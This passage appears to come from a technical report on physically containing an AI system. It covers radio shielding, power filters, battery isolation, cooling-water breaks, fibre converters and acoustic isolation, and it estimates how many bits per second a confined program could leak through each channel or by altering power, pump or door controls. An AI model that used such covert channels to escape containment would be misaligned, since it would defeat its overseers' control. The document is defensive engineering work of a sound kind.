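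Doors have the longest gap and wear the most. Most doors have rows of springy beryllium-copper fingers around the edge, which press against the frame and carry current across the joint. Dirt, corrosion or a few broken fingers interrupt the contact. Some sliding doors instead use air pressure to force metal plates against the frame. These seal better than other types, according to NAVFAC, but typically take seven seconds or more to open.

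A shielded door blocks signals only while it is closed. If an open doorway provides no attenuation, one second with the door open lets out as much signal energy as ten billion seconds, or more than 300 years, behind 100 dB of shielding. For this reason, TEMPEST rooms often have a shielded vestibule with two doors and an interlock or alarm to keep at least one door shut.

Air and water need permanent openings in the shield. Engineers pass them through metal tubes called waveguides below cutoff, which block radio waves below a cutoff frequency. A wave can travel along such a tube only if its wavelength is short enough to fit across it. Longer waves fade exponentially as they enter. For a round tube filled with air, the cutoff frequency in gigahertz is 17.6 divided by the diameter in centimetres, so a tube one centimetre wide blocks waves below 17.6 GHz. Well below the cutoff, the attenuation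 is about 32 dB for each length of tube equal to its diameter.

Long, narrow tubes therefore work best. Builders pack many of them side by side in a honeycomb to let enough air through. A typical cell is 6.3 millimetres wide and 25 millimetres deep, with a cutoff near 28 GHz. It attenuates signals by about 128 dB at low frequencies and 119 dB at 10 GHz. A plain ventilation duct 30 centimetres across has a cutoff below 600 MHz and would let higher frequencies through.

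A honeycomb cell offers little resistance above its cutoff frequency, which is why light passes through it. The tube also stops working if any conductor runs through it, because the two form a cable with no cutoff. NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026) therefore bans wires, metal operating rods and the metal strengthening strands of fibre-optic cables from these tubes. It also requires the tubes to be at least five times as long as they are wide, which gives about 160 dB of attenuation well below cutoff.

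Electrical lines that have to enter need filters where they cross the wall, because a cable picks up fields on one side and radiates them on the other. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* describes facilities whose owners filtered every power line but not the data lines, because the data lines came up through the concrete floor. Those lines need filters too, wherever they enter. The magazine suggests using glass fibre, which carries no current and can pass through an inexpensive waveguide. This prevents radio leaks through the fibre, but the light inside it can still carry data out.

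### The 60 dB and 100 dB classes

The 2026 NAVFAC document is a template for bolted rooms smaller than 50 square metres that need a lower level of protection over a short service life. Its default requirement is 60 dB of shielding against electric fields and radio waves from 1 kHz to 18 GHz. For magnetic fields, the requirement is 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz. Designers can change these numbers for a particular project.

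The stricter class follows NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification that the agency doesn't release to the public. According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine), it mainly requires metal on all six sides, shielded doors, filters, treated openings, and shielding performance of up to 100 dB between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. The table compares the public figures for rooms of both classes.

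| Room | Magnetic fields | Electric fields and radio waves |
|---|---|---|
| Bolted, 2026 template (NAVFAC) | 20 dB at 10 kHz; 50 dB at 10 MHz | 60 dB, 1 kHz to 18 GHz |
| Welded, 2011 template (NAVFAC) | 60 dB at 14 kHz; 100 dB at 200 kHz | 100 dB, 1 kHz to 10 GHz |
| Modular, sold as meeting NSA 94-106 (ETS-Lindgren) | 20 dB at 1 kHz; 56 dB at 14 kHz; 100 dB at 100 kHz | At least 100 dB, 14 kHz to 40 GHz |

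The 40 dB difference between the classes is a factor of 10,000 in power. In the earlier example of a computer that emits a microwatt, the weaker shield raises the upper limit on leakage from 36,000 bits per second to about 360 million. No real receiver would come near that figure, but a 60 dB room can't guarantee a low limit on leakage without other defences.

A room can also be officially approved for secrets and shield much less than either class. US intelligence agencies build rooms for their most sensitive material, called SCIFs, under a directive called ICD 705. The directive's technical specification doesn't always require radio shielding. When it does, it shows a layer of foil between two layers of drywall, extending a few inches onto the floor and ceiling. The screws that hold the outer drywall go through the foil. Some project documents still cite ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 together,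 as if meeting one meant meeting the other.

*In Compliance Magazine* compared measurements from an ICD 705 room and an NSA 94-106 room. The ICD 705 room provided at least 55 dB less shielding on average, and up to 80 dB less at worst. A 55 dB difference means that over 300,000 times as much power gets out.

The comparison is rough because the testers measured the first room at 90 MHz, 900 MHz and 6 GHz, and the second at 100 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz. The ICD 705 room had windows, which the directive discourages, and its owners had asked for only 10 to 30 dB. Its shielded doors, filters and waveguides for air and plumbing were better than the directive requires, but they didn't make up for the windows and pierced foil. The builders also hadn't yet put up the final layer of drywall, whose screws would probably have lowered the result further. According to the magazine, the rods that hold up pipes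 and ducts can require hundreds or thousands of holes in a ceiling's shield, and contractors with no experience of shielding usually drill them.

### Ageing and upkeep

A shield becomes less effective after its acceptance test as its seams deteriorate. Bolted metal pieces touch only at microscopic high points, where an insulating oxide film forms over time. Modular panels also have a wooden core that swells in damp air and shrinks as it dries, which loosens the seams.

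An Army study from 1981, cited by NAVFAC, found that bolted rooms lose 15 to 20 dB of shielding in three years even under ideal laboratory conditions. In worse surroundings, a loss of 40 dB within six months to a year would not be unusual, especially at the doors. A second Army study found some door types lose up to 15 dB in four months of routine use. Welded rooms hold up far better, although their doors still wear. These studies are more than 40 years old, and newer doors and finishes may last longer, but current contracts still assume a lot of maintenance.

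Under the 2026 template, designers should not accept doors tested to fewer than 50,000 openings and closings without consulting NAVFAC's specialists. At 50 openings a day, that is less than three years' use. The supplier must guarantee a door's attenuation for 15 years if the owner maintains it properly, but the guarantee on its moving parts lasts one year or 50,000 cycles. The room's overall performance must be under warranty for at least one year. The contractor must supply twice as many spare gaskets (the conductive strips that seal joints) as are installed, along with two years' worth of door parts and cleaning supplies.

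Builders look for leaks with a sniffer. They feed a signal into the metal skin and move a hand-held detector along every seam, marking any point where the reading changes by more than 10 dB. Contractors leave permanent test leads on the outside so that staff can repeat the check years later. The sniffer isn't calibrated, though, and NAVFAC warns against using it for the final test. In the final test, an independent laboratory places a transmitting antenna on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. The doors must be shut and the filters carrying their normal load.

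Test standards differ on which side of the shield the transmitter goes. The NAVFAC template for welded rooms explains that IEEE 299, the main civilian method, puts the source outside and the receiver inside, while an older NSA method puts the source inside to imitate a leak. The two should agree in theory, but a source inside can fill the whole room with radio waves while testers search the outer surface, where echoes disturb the readings less. The NSA arrangement suits a confined AI better because it tests for signals leaving the room.

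The choice of frequencies is a bigger concern. According to the same template, IEEE 299 requires only five tests: one magnetic at 150 kHz, three electric, and one radio at 400 MHz. A room could pass all five and still leak badly at 3 GHz or 1 kHz. That may be tolerable for equipment that emits mainly at known frequencies, but a guarantee about every program requires a sweep across the whole range in which the hardware can emit. The standard allows for wider testing, with a usual range of 9 kHz to 18 GHz that can be extended down to 50 Hz and up to 100 GHz, according to IEEE (2006).

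### Why AI racks are hard to enclose

The Signal Corps rejected Bell's shielded cipher machine partly because it trapped heat, a problem that is much larger for AI hardware. MIRI notes that an enclosure around AI racks would need openings for high-power airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links, and that each opening would need complex treatment for the shielding to reach the 100 dB class.

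A rack of AI chips may draw 100 kilowatts or more, which is difficult to remove with air through shielded vents. A cubic metre of air that warms by 10 degrees Celsius carries away about 12 kilojoules. The smallest vent in the NAVFAC template is 30 centimetres square and can remove about 3 kilowatts at 3 metres per second, the air speed the template uses for rating honeycomb. Cooling 100 kilowatts by air alone would take about thirty of these vents for intake and another thirty for exhaust, each with a welded or bolted frame that could leak.

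Liquid cooling reduces the airflow needed but adds pipes. A pipe wider than about 13 millimetres may need a honeycomb insert to provide 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz, and the insert slows the flow. The cutoff formula is also for air-filled pipes. Water slows radio waves by a factor of about nine, which lowers the cutoff frequency by the same factor. Water also absorbs strongly at high frequencies, which offsets some of the lost shielding, but a defender should measure a filled pipe instead of relying on the formula.

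Fibre links are a problem because there are so many of them. Servers that train a model together exchange data constantly, so a shield around each group of racks may have hundreds of optical links crossing it. Enclosing the whole cluster keeps those links inside but requires a much larger room. Such rooms exist, and NAVFAC was already describing shielded spaces of more than 1,800 square metres in 1988. They need allowances for thermal expansion and for building columns that pass through the shield, and every additional metre of seam needs testing.

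MIRI accepts weaker shielding and proposes a cheap sheet-metal enclosure that covers at least five sides, with honeycomb mesh over the openings and at least two right-angled bends in the ducts. Radio noise would mask any signals that still escape. The mesh probably blocks more radio waves than the bends do, since a wide metal duct guides waves around corners fairly well. The design fits MIRI's target of limiting leaks to a few thousand bits per second. Confining a single AI system requires a stricter limit, but may be easier if the system fits on a few racks in one welded room and doesn't need fast links to anything outside.

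### What the limit depends on

A shield meets the first of the four tests for a safeguard because its attenuation doesn't depend on which program is running. But any limit on leakage must be based on the attenuation at the weakest frequency and the weakest spot on the wall, since a program that tried everything might find them. An average over the wall, or over a handful of test frequencies, isn't enough to set that limit.

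Knowing the full design doesn't help the system either, if the defender has calculated the limit this way. Government practice is more secretive. NAVFAC tells designers to check that stating a project's location and shielding requirement in the same document doesn't raise the document's classification. This secrecy makes sense when a spy could choose between several buildings, but the metal shields equally well if the figures become public.

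A program can't alter a welded wall, but it might be able to affect a powered door, a motorised vent or the compressor that keeps a pneumatic seal tight, if the same building network controls them and the computer. Fire safety makes this harder to rule out by design, because the template for welded rooms requires sliding doors to release and open by hand if the air pressure fails, so that nobody gets trapped. Losing pressure therefore also breaks the seal. These controls need to be on separate equipment that the confined system can't reach.

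If an outsider only listens, who they are matters less than it did for the wartime control zone, because shielding weakens the signal by the same amount however good the receiver is. But Awal and Rahman (2026) found in *ShieldBypass* that when an outsider actively probes the device, a passive shield doesn't remove information from the reflected signals, although they tested small shields over circuit boards, not whole rooms.

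The physical limit therefore applies to the room as built and maintained, which only measurement can establish. MIRI suggests switching on a strong radio source inside the enclosure and measuring what reaches the outside, a simple check that inspectors could repeat often. For a 30-day experiment, the defender could run a full sweep before and after and base the limit on the worse result. If the door lost 15 dB of shielding in between, the signal power escaping at the end was about thirty times what the first test implied.

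## Filtered and isolated power, cooling water and cables

Shielding does not stop a signal that leaves along a wire. An enclosed computer still needs electricity and cooling, and usually an earth connection and a data link, all of which must cross the shielding. The power cable is the hardest to secure, because its current normally rises and falls with the computer's workload.

### What a power filter lets through

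The standard protection for a power cable is a low-pass filter, which lets slow electrical changes through and blocks fast ones. In a simple filter, an inductor, a coil of wire in series with the cable, opposes changes in current, especially fast ones. A capacitor connects the cable to earth and lets fast changes flow there easily. Mains current alternates only 50 or 60 times a second, so it gets through with little loss, while a radio-frequency signal from the computer mostly drains to earth.

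The passband, the range of frequencies that the filter lets through, extends from zero to a cutoff frequency at which half of a signal's power still gets through. The stopband, in which the manufacturer guarantees a certain attenuation, starts at a higher frequency. For power lines, the US Department of Defense's *Red/Black Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (1987) give a typical attenuation of at least 100 dB from 14 kHz to 1 GHz. NAVFAC suggests the same attenuation from 14 kHz to 10 GHz in its 2026 template, and ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Tempest Powerline Filters* lists a product that provides it from 14 kHz to 40 GHz. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, describes stopbands that start at 10 or 100 kHz, depending on the risk to the building.

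Slow changes in the computer's workload occur at frequencies well below these. If a rack's power draw rises and falls once a second, the mains current grows and shrinks with it. On a 50-hertz supply, this adds components at 49 and 51 hertz to the current. A filter that removed them would have to separate them from the 50-hertz current, and would also stop the rack from getting more power when it needed more.

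MIRI notes that the passband has to reach at least ten times the mains frequency, because a narrower one would waste significant power. Commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically leave a passband in the kilohertz range. MIRI's estimate of 10,000 to 66,600 bits per second for one power cable is the capacity of this passband, so it applies to a cable that already has a good filter. Even the narrowest passband MIRI considers practical, about 600 hertz, would carry 600 to 4,000 bits per second under the same assumptions.

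The upper figures assume a signal 100 times stronger than the noise. A program that can vary a rack's power draw by several kilowatts might exceed that ratio, and each further tenfold increase would add about 33,000 bits per second to the capacity of a 10 kHz passband. MIRI cites a demonstration in which software sent 1,000 bits per second over a power line without added hardware. MIRI proposes masking the remaining signals with noise.

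The filter also lets some signal through in its stopband. At 100 dB of attenuation, each microwatt of signal could carry up to 36,000 bits per second if thermal noise were the only noise, the same limit as for a 100 dB wall. Real mains wiring is much noisier, but most of that noise comes from other people's appliances, which a defender can't rely on staying switched on.

### Loads, neutral wires and second filters

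A filter can perform worse in use than on the test bench. A large current can saturate the magnetic core of the inductor, which raises the cutoff frequency and so lets a wider band of frequencies through. The usual American test method requires measurements under load only between 100 kHz and 20 MHz, so it can miss this effect below 100 kHz, where it matters most. NAVFAC therefore asks for a modified test that goes down to 14 kHz and uses load currents above 100 amperes. Filters that keep their rated performance at full load below 100 kHz are usually two to three times heavier than those that don't.

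Adding a second filter doesn't reliably double the attenuation. According to the US Department of Defense, two filters in series behave as a single filter with different characteristics, and may use more power or fail to work as intended. The department prefers a filter inside each machine, where the load is fairly steady, over one large filter for a whole building. A shielded AI rack also needs a filter at the wall, so testers should measure the two together instead of adding their ratings.

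The neutral wire, which carries the return current, also needs a filter. The US Department of Defense allows designers to omit this filter if the neutral stays within one volt of earth. That may be reasonable for trusted equipment, but one volt is far larger than the signals a sensitive receiver can detect. NAVFAC's template includes a filter for every conductor that crosses the shield, which is safer when a program may be signalling deliberately.

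MIRI expects power filters to be among the largest costs of its design. It could only roughly estimate their bulk price because suppliers mostly build them to order by hand.

### Flattening the supply with stored energy

A filter can't hide slow changes because it stores very little energy. The power drawn from outside always satisfies

P_outside = P_computer + P_losses + dE/dt

where E is the energy in any store between the computer and the outside supply, and dE/dt is the rate at which the store fills. If the outside draw stays constant while the computer's draw changes, the store has to absorb the difference. Once the store is full or empty, either the outside draw has to change or something has to hold the computer's load steady.

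The size of the store therefore determines how slow a change it can hide. Suppose a rack's draw can vary between 20 and 100 kilowatts, and the outside supply provides a constant 60. The store has to supply 40 kilojoules if the rack runs at maximum for one second, and 40 kilowatt-hours, 3,600 times as much, if it does so for an hour.

Some AI racks already contain a little energy storage. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that store 65 joules for each graphics processor, in capacitors that fill about half the supply's volume. For a rack of 72 processors, this comes to 4.7 kilojoules, enough to run a 100-kilowatt rack for about a twentieth of a second. In a test that trained a language model, the new supplies cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30 per cent and largely removed the rapid fluctuations that the older supplies passed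 on to the grid.

NVIDIA designed this system to protect the electricity grid, and has also studied power smoothing with Microsoft and OpenAI. When a job ends, the processors deliberately burn power for a while to avoid a sudden drop. The capacitors give some protection against faster signals, but they can't smooth out a change that lasts several seconds.

Motor-generator sets have a similar limit. An electric motor on the outside supply turns a generator that powers the computer. If part of the shaft connecting them is non-conducting, no current can flow between them through the shaft. According to the US Department of Defense, this may isolate the computer well enough for TEMPEST purposes. But the shaft still transmits power, so the motor draws more from the outside supply when the computer uses more.

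A flywheel on the shaft delays this response. Suppose it stores a megajoule at full speed, and the generator's output is acceptable until the speed drops by 5 per cent. The drop releases about 10 per cent of the stored energy, because the energy is proportional to the square of the speed. This energy can supply a 40-kilowatt increase in load for about two and a half seconds. Such a machine blocks fast electrical signals very well, but slow ones still reach the outside meter.

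An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually keeps its battery fully charged, so the power it draws from outside also follows the computer's load. To hide slow changes in that load, the battery has to run the computer without the outside draw adjusting to match.

### Running from a battery for an hour or a day

A 100-kilowatt rack uses 100 kilowatt-hours in an hour, about the capacity of a large electric car's battery. Running it for a day takes 2,400 kilowatt-hours, or about 24 such batteries, before losses. The defender has to size the battery for the rack's maximum draw. If it were sized for the average draw, a demanding program could drain it early, and the time of the shutdown would leak information.

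With two batteries, one can run the rack while the other recharges. If the defender swaps and recharges them on a fixed schedule, an outsider can't see when the rack was busy within each period. But a charger that refills the battery completely still reveals the total energy used in that period. The table gives an upper limit on this leak, assuming the rack can use any amount of energy from zero to its maximum and an outside meter can distinguish totals one kilowatt-hour or one watt-hour apart.

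| Recharge | Storage needed | Leak with a 1 kWh meter | Leak with a 1 Wh meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100 kWh | 6.7 bits per recharge (0.0018 bits per second) | 16.6 bits per recharge (0.0046 bits per second) |
| Every day | 2,400 kWh | 11.2 bits per recharge (0.00013 bits per second) | 21.2 bits per recharge (0.00025 bits per second) |

With the better meter, hourly recharging exceeds the limit of 0.002 bits per second that the 1993 covert-channel guide suggested for short-lived encryption keys. Daily recharging is well below that limit, but a 64-bit key could still leak in four recharges. A 30-day experiment with daily recharging could leak up to 636 bits, or about 80 characters. Making the meter a thousand times more precise adds only about ten bits per recharge.

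The defender can remove this leak by applying Lampson's remedy for covert channels to electricity. The defender draws the same amount of energy every day, enough for the rack's maximum use, and turns whatever the rack doesn't use into heat in a resistor, so the electricity bill is always the maximum.

The cooling equipment needs the same power isolation. If it runs on ordinary mains power outside the boundary, it will draw more electricity whenever the rack gives off more heat, and the outside meter will show much of the variation in power use that the battery was meant to hide.

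A generator inside the boundary removes the need for a power cable from outside. The US Department of Defense considers it ideal to have the power source entirely within the controlled space, though only a few facilities do. Fuel deliveries still reveal how much energy the system uses. A diesel engine supplying 100 kilowatts burns roughly 650 litres a day, so a tank of about 20,000 litres would need refilling about once a month, and each refill would reveal only the total used since the last one. The engine's noise, heat and exhaust also vary with its load, so they need protection too.

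### Earth connections and the enclosure itself

Removing the power cable leaves other metal that can carry a signal. Most electrical equipment has an earth connection, which sends fault current into the ground instead of through a person. A power filter also sends the signals it removes into this connection, so a long earth wire running through a public part of the building could carry them to a listener.

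The US Department of Defense recommends a ring of buried copper wire around the building with rods driven into the ground, and a total resistance to earth of at most 10 ohms. It also warns that someone could tap the rods. Low resistance reduces the voltage that a stray current produces but doesn't eliminate it, so the department regards grounding as weaker protection than shielding.

Every cable and pipe should enter through one metal plate with a short, wide connection to earth, because lightning could drive enormous currents between two separate plates. ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs v15*, the US intelligence agencies' specification for secure rooms, similarly recommends that electrical utilities enter at a single point.

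NAVFAC's template gives the shielded room only one earth connection, a brass or bronze stud that passes through the entrance plate. Current needs a complete loop, which a single connection doesn't provide, so the rest of the room must not touch the building. The template puts plastic film and hardboard under the floor and recommends at least 25 millimetres of air around any building column that passes through the room. These gaps work best at low frequencies, because at high frequencies the metal on either side of a gap acts as a capacitor and lets some current across.

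MIRI considers signals in the walls of racks and enclosures a trivial problem, which defenders can solve by making sure that the racks don't touch the enclosures. This is somewhat optimistic, because electrical safety normally requires a metal rack to be connected to earth. A single deliberate connection at the entrance plate would meet both needs, but someone has to check that no bolt, cable tray or pipe has added another.

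### Pipes and cooling water

Metal pipes can carry current out of a room as wires do. ODNI lists two possible remedies, grounding the pipe or inserting a section that doesn't conduct. The US Department of Defense recommends grounding, with a metal joint all the way around the pipe where it crosses the entrance plate. NAVFAC requires a non-conducting section at least 15 centimetres long, outside the shield and within 5 centimetres of it. The two can work together, with the joint at the wall sending most of the current to earth and the non-conducting section just beyond it interrupting the rest.

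The plastic section doesn't stop current in the water. MIRI calculates that a hidden transmitter could send about 1.5 million bits per second to a sensitive receiver through a column of treated coolant two metres long and one square centimetre in cross-section, even though the column has a resistance of about 20 million ohms. But MIRI's own values, a bandwidth of 100 kHz and a signal 34 dB above the noise, give about 1.1 million. An AI system without a hidden transmitter would have much more trouble putting a signal into the water, since the metal parts that touch the coolant are normally earthed, but nobody appears to have measured how much gets through.

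A short, wide pipe provides less isolation. With the same coolant, a 15-centimetre plastic section of a pipe 5 centimetres across has a resistance of only about 76,000 ohms. Requirements for isolating TEMPEST rooms have ranged from 1,000 to 15,000 ohms or more, so this pipe could pass the usual test and still conduct a weak signal.

MIRI proposes letting the cooling water fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure, and grounding the water in the tank. A transparent plastic tank would let inspectors see the air gap, and the gap would also stop sound from travelling along the water. The stream has to break into drops, because an unbroken jet still conducts electricity, and wet tank walls could also conduct it. The water loses pressure in the fall, so the system needs an extra pump, and exposure to air can corrode or contaminate the cooling equipment.

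Many liquid-cooled systems already have a heat exchanger, in which thin metal plates separate two water circuits. If builders connect the plates firmly to the enclosure, they put earthed metal between the rack's water and the building's. This would probably be easier to run than a waterfall, but it is a form of grounding, so the defender would have to measure how well it works.

### Telephone wires and optical fibre

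Wires for telephones, alarms and data pose a different problem, because they are meant to carry information. Filters on voice lines have to let speech through, and the US Department of Defense gives their range as 300 to 4,000 hertz. A filter listed in the online catalogue DirectIndustry, with an impedance typical of telephone lines, has a cutoff at 3,000 or 5,000 hertz. A program that can reach such a line could use all the frequencies the filter lets through, so removing the wire is safest.

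If a data link is necessary, an optical isolator can break the electrical connection by converting the signal to light and back, either across a small gap or through a fibre. Its circuits respond only to voltages in the intended range, so a weak stray signal on the same wire doesn't get across. The US Department of Defense prefers the fibre version for shielded rooms because the fibre can leave the room through a waveguide.

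The light in a fibre can also carry more than the official data. MIRI lists extra wavelengths that a monitor doesn't detect, small changes in timing, and changes in polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates). It proposes ending the fibre at the boundary, converting the light into an electrical signal, and using a separate laser to send the data onward. If the defender controls the converter, no light from inside the enclosure leaves through the fibre.

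The converter passes on only the data's ones and zeros, so any message in the colour, polarisation or exact brightness of the light is lost. A message in the data itself gets through unchanged. A message in the timing may also get through, unless the converter stores the data and sends it at fixed times, in blocks of fixed size. The equipment on each side also needs its own power supply, because a shared one would add a wire across the boundary.

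MIRI estimates that a self-contained group of racks answering users' questions would need only a handful of converters, at a few hundred dollars each. Training a model across many groups could take hundreds of converters per group, which would cost a single-digit percentage of what the servers cost. As a cheaper option, MIRI suggests sensors that check many fibres in turn, at random, and whose capabilities are kept secret from the other side. This is an ignorance-based safeguard because it relies on that secrecy, whereas a converter keeps out unofficial light signals even if the system knows exactly how the converter works.

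### Applying the four questions

Complete knowledge of the design doesn't weaken any of the defences in this table, so it covers only the other three questions.

| Defence | What it limits for every program | What the system might alter | What a better receiver could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power filter | Signals in the stopband, but not slower ones | The cutoff, if a heavy load saturates the inductor | More from the passband, and from the weak signal left in the stopband |
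| Battery with fixed recharging | Everything on the power line except one total per recharge | The battery's controls and switches | A more precise total |
| Non-conducting pipe section | Low-frequency current in the pipe wall, but not in the water | Nothing, without physical access | More from the water and at high frequencies |
| Falling water | Low-frequency current in the water | The flow, if it controls the pumps | More at high frequencies |
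| Fibre converter | Everything in the light except the data and its timing | The converter's software | Nothing extra from the light |

The battery's limit depends on its switches keeping the rack disconnected from the outside supply. Many UPS units communicate with the computers they power so the computers can shut down safely before the battery runs out. Software can also adjust NVIDIA's power-smoothing settings. A confined system that could change such settings might make a flat power supply vary with its work again. Safer controls would use a timer and mechanical switches with no data connection to the rack, arranged so that a battery can't connect to the rack and the charger at the same time.

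Some UPS units also have a bypass that connects the load directly to the incoming line if the unit fails. The US Department of Defense forbids using the bypass with equipment that handles unencrypted secrets. The same rule makes sense for a confined AI, particularly if an overload can trigger the bypass, because the program controls the load. Without a bypass, a UPS failure shuts the computer down, which may ruin the experiment but doesn't open a new path for leaks.

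## Isolation from sound, vibration, heat and light

Filters and breaks in the wiring stop electric currents, but a computer also makes noise, shakes the floor, warms its cooling water and often has indicator lights. Light is the easiest of these to stop, because any steel enclosure already blocks it except at holes. Light passing through a soundproof window can still reveal sound in the room, as when speech was recovered from the light of a hanging bulb. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, part of the SL5 standard, prohibits windows in rooms that hold protected AI models. Where a safety code requires one, it must not open and must have optical shielding. Light also passes straight through a honeycomb vent, so the vent needs a bend behind it, painted matt black. If the paint reflects 5 per cent of the light, each reflection weakens it by 13 dB.

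### Sound through walls

Sound partly reflects wherever it passes from one material into another. The amount reflected depends on the materials' acoustic impedance, which is density multiplied by the speed of sound. The impedance of steel is about 100,000 times that of air, so only about 0.004 per cent of the sound power in air enters a steel surface, a loss of 44 dB. The sound loses another 44 dB on leaving the other side. MIRI therefore gives 88 dB as the loss through a single metal panel.

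This is too generous for a thin sheet at most frequencies, because the whole sheet moves back and forth and pushes on the air beyond it. The loss in decibels then depends on the sheet's mass:

L = 10 log₁₀[1 + (π f m / Z)²]

Here f is the frequency, m is the mass in kilograms of a square metre of the sheet, and Z is the impedance of air, about 413 in the same units. For a millimetre of steel, the formula gives 88 dB at 400 kHz, 70 dB at 55 kHz, 36 dB at 1 kHz, 16 dB at 100 Hz and about 1 dB at 10 Hz. For a concrete wall 20 centimetres thick, it gives 51 dB at 100 Hz and 31 dB at 10 Hz. Real walls block less sound than this at some frequencies because they also bend.

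A metal enclosure built to block radio waves is also a good barrier to ultrasound, which is sound too high-pitched for people to hear. Ultrasound can carry a lot of data. MIRI cites purpose-built devices that sent 800,000 bits per second across 0.7 metres of open air and 180,000 across 6 metres. Low-pitched sound carries far less data, but blocking it takes heavy masonry.

Small gaps can undo much of this isolation. If a wall of 20 square metres reduces sound by 50 dB, a hole of two square centimetres that lets sound pass freely doubles the sound power that gets out. A 0.2 mm crack under a door one metre wide has the same area. Honeycomb vents do not help, because their narrow tubes have a cutoff frequency for radio waves but not for sound. MIRI estimates that each right-angled bend in a duct reduces ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB. Sound at 100 Hz goes around the same bends easily because its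 wavelength is more than three metres.

### What the Sound Transmission Class leaves out

Builders rate walls and doors by their Sound Transmission Class (STC). The Steel Door Institute's *Guidelines for Acoustical Performance of Standard Steel Doors & Frames* define it as a single number for the sound lost over a set range of frequencies. This range, 125 to 4,000 Hz, covers most of human speech. A laboratory measures the loss in 16 frequency bands and compares the results with a standard curve that is lower at low frequencies. Testers raise the curve until the measured losses fall short of it by 32 dB in total or by 8 dB in any one band. The rating is the curve's height at 500 Hz.

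IAC Acoustics' *Noise Lock Door Brochure* (2017) gives measurements for a door rated STC 43. The door reduces sound by 51 dB at 4,000 Hz and 23 dB at 125 Hz, but only 12 dB at 80 Hz, where it lets through about a sixteenth of the power. The result at 80 Hz doesn't count towards the rating.

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets two levels of sound isolation. Sound Group 3, the minimum for the perimeter, requires STC 45, at which someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but not understand it. Rooms with amplified speech need Sound Group 4, which requires STC 50, at which even brass music or a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible. NAVFAC's 2026 template for shielded rooms lets designers choose STC 30, 45 or 50. It describes 30 as minimal and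 says TEMPEST uses may need 45 or more.

These levels concern what a person can overhear. The official specification's descriptions of both groups refer to the human ear, and its tests need only cover the frequencies of normal speech. It states that its acoustic rules protect conversations from being overheard by accident and are not intended to stop deliberate technical interception. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a properly built SCIF as "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques".

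A microphone connected to a computer can pick up much more than an ear can. Suppose a program controlled 80 dB of sound, roughly the level in a busy server room, and a wall reduced it by 50 dB at every frequency. The wall would meet the stricter of the two government levels, but the remaining 30 dB would be about as strong as the background noise in a quiet room. Across 4,000 hertz, up to 4,000 bits per second could leak, though a rack's fans and coils could probably use only a small fraction of this capacity.

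The rating also comes from a laboratory test. Ear to the Ground's *Acoustic Design Considerations for SCIFs in the U.S. & Canada* reports that finished rooms often fall short of it. The official specification allows for this by accepting a result five points lower in tests of the completed room. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, warns that project specifications have sometimes used STC arbitrarily or improperly.

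*ICD 705 Facility Requirements* nevertheless adopts Sound Groups 3 and 4 for AI facilities. These ratings are reasonable for keeping staff conversations private. To contain an AI system, the defender would also have to measure the finished room from a few hertz to several hundred kilohertz and, as with radio shielding, base any limit on the frequency at which the room isolates least.

### Doors that must stop both sound and radio

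An acoustic door closes against a soft, airtight seal, usually of rubber, which doesn't conduct electricity, but a radio-shielded door needs bare metal contact around its whole edge. In about 2022, In Compliance Magazine reported that no door on the market met both the usual acoustic requirement for a SCIF and the 100 dB radio requirement of NSA 94-106. Fitting a high-security lock to a 100 dB door also usually meant taking the lock apart, which voided its security rating. Builders instead installed two doors, one acoustic and one shielded, in a vestibule or an enlarged door frame.

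Doors that combine soundproofing with a lower level of radio shielding have since appeared. Locksmith Ledger's *Krieger RF and Acoustical Hybrid Door* (2023) describes one rated at STC 51 with 40 dB of radio shielding, which may be enough for many government rooms. A 2025 revision of ICD 705 made radio shielding a general requirement for SCIFs, including their doors, according to Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025). DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) gives the required level as at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. Existing rooms have until the end of 2028 to comply, so manufacturers have a good reason to develop combined doors.

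The 2022 statement may also be out of date for 100 dB of shielding. SDM Magazine's *Ceco Door Solution Reduces Interference* reports up to 103 dB between 9 kHz and 18 GHz, with optional construction up to STC 50. Ceco (2025) markets a combined radio and acoustic door that it has tested with a type of lock used in SCIFs. But these separate maximums don't prove that one door achieves both, so a buyer should ask for both results from the same door, with its lock fitted. The vestibule is still the better choice for a confined AI, because the room should have one anyway to keep the shielding closed.

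### Vibration through floors and pipes

STC applies only to sound in air. WBDG's *UFC 3-450-01 Acoustical Analysis Sample Report* explains that building engineers use a separate rating, the Impact Isolation Class, for sound that travels through the structure. That rating mainly covers footsteps, so it is no more useful than STC for a computer.

Solids carry sound well. MIRI cites purpose-built devices that sent 17 million bits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel and 2 million through 50 millimetres of aluminium. An AI system wouldn't have such devices unless someone installed them, but its pumps, fans and transformers shake whatever they touch.

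MIRI calls the defence trivial, since it consists of leaving air between the racks and putting vibration isolators underneath. The air gap works well because little sound passes from metal into air and back into metal. A vacuum would carry no sound, but the atmosphere would press on the walls around it with the weight of about ten tonnes per square metre, and any supports holding the walls apart would carry vibration. A vacuum gap is therefore more practical around a small component than around a room.

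The rack still has to stand on something, and the isolators under it are springs or rubber pads. Their transmissibility, T, is the force that reaches the floor divided by the force that the machine produces:

T = √{[1 + (2ζr)²] / [(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]}

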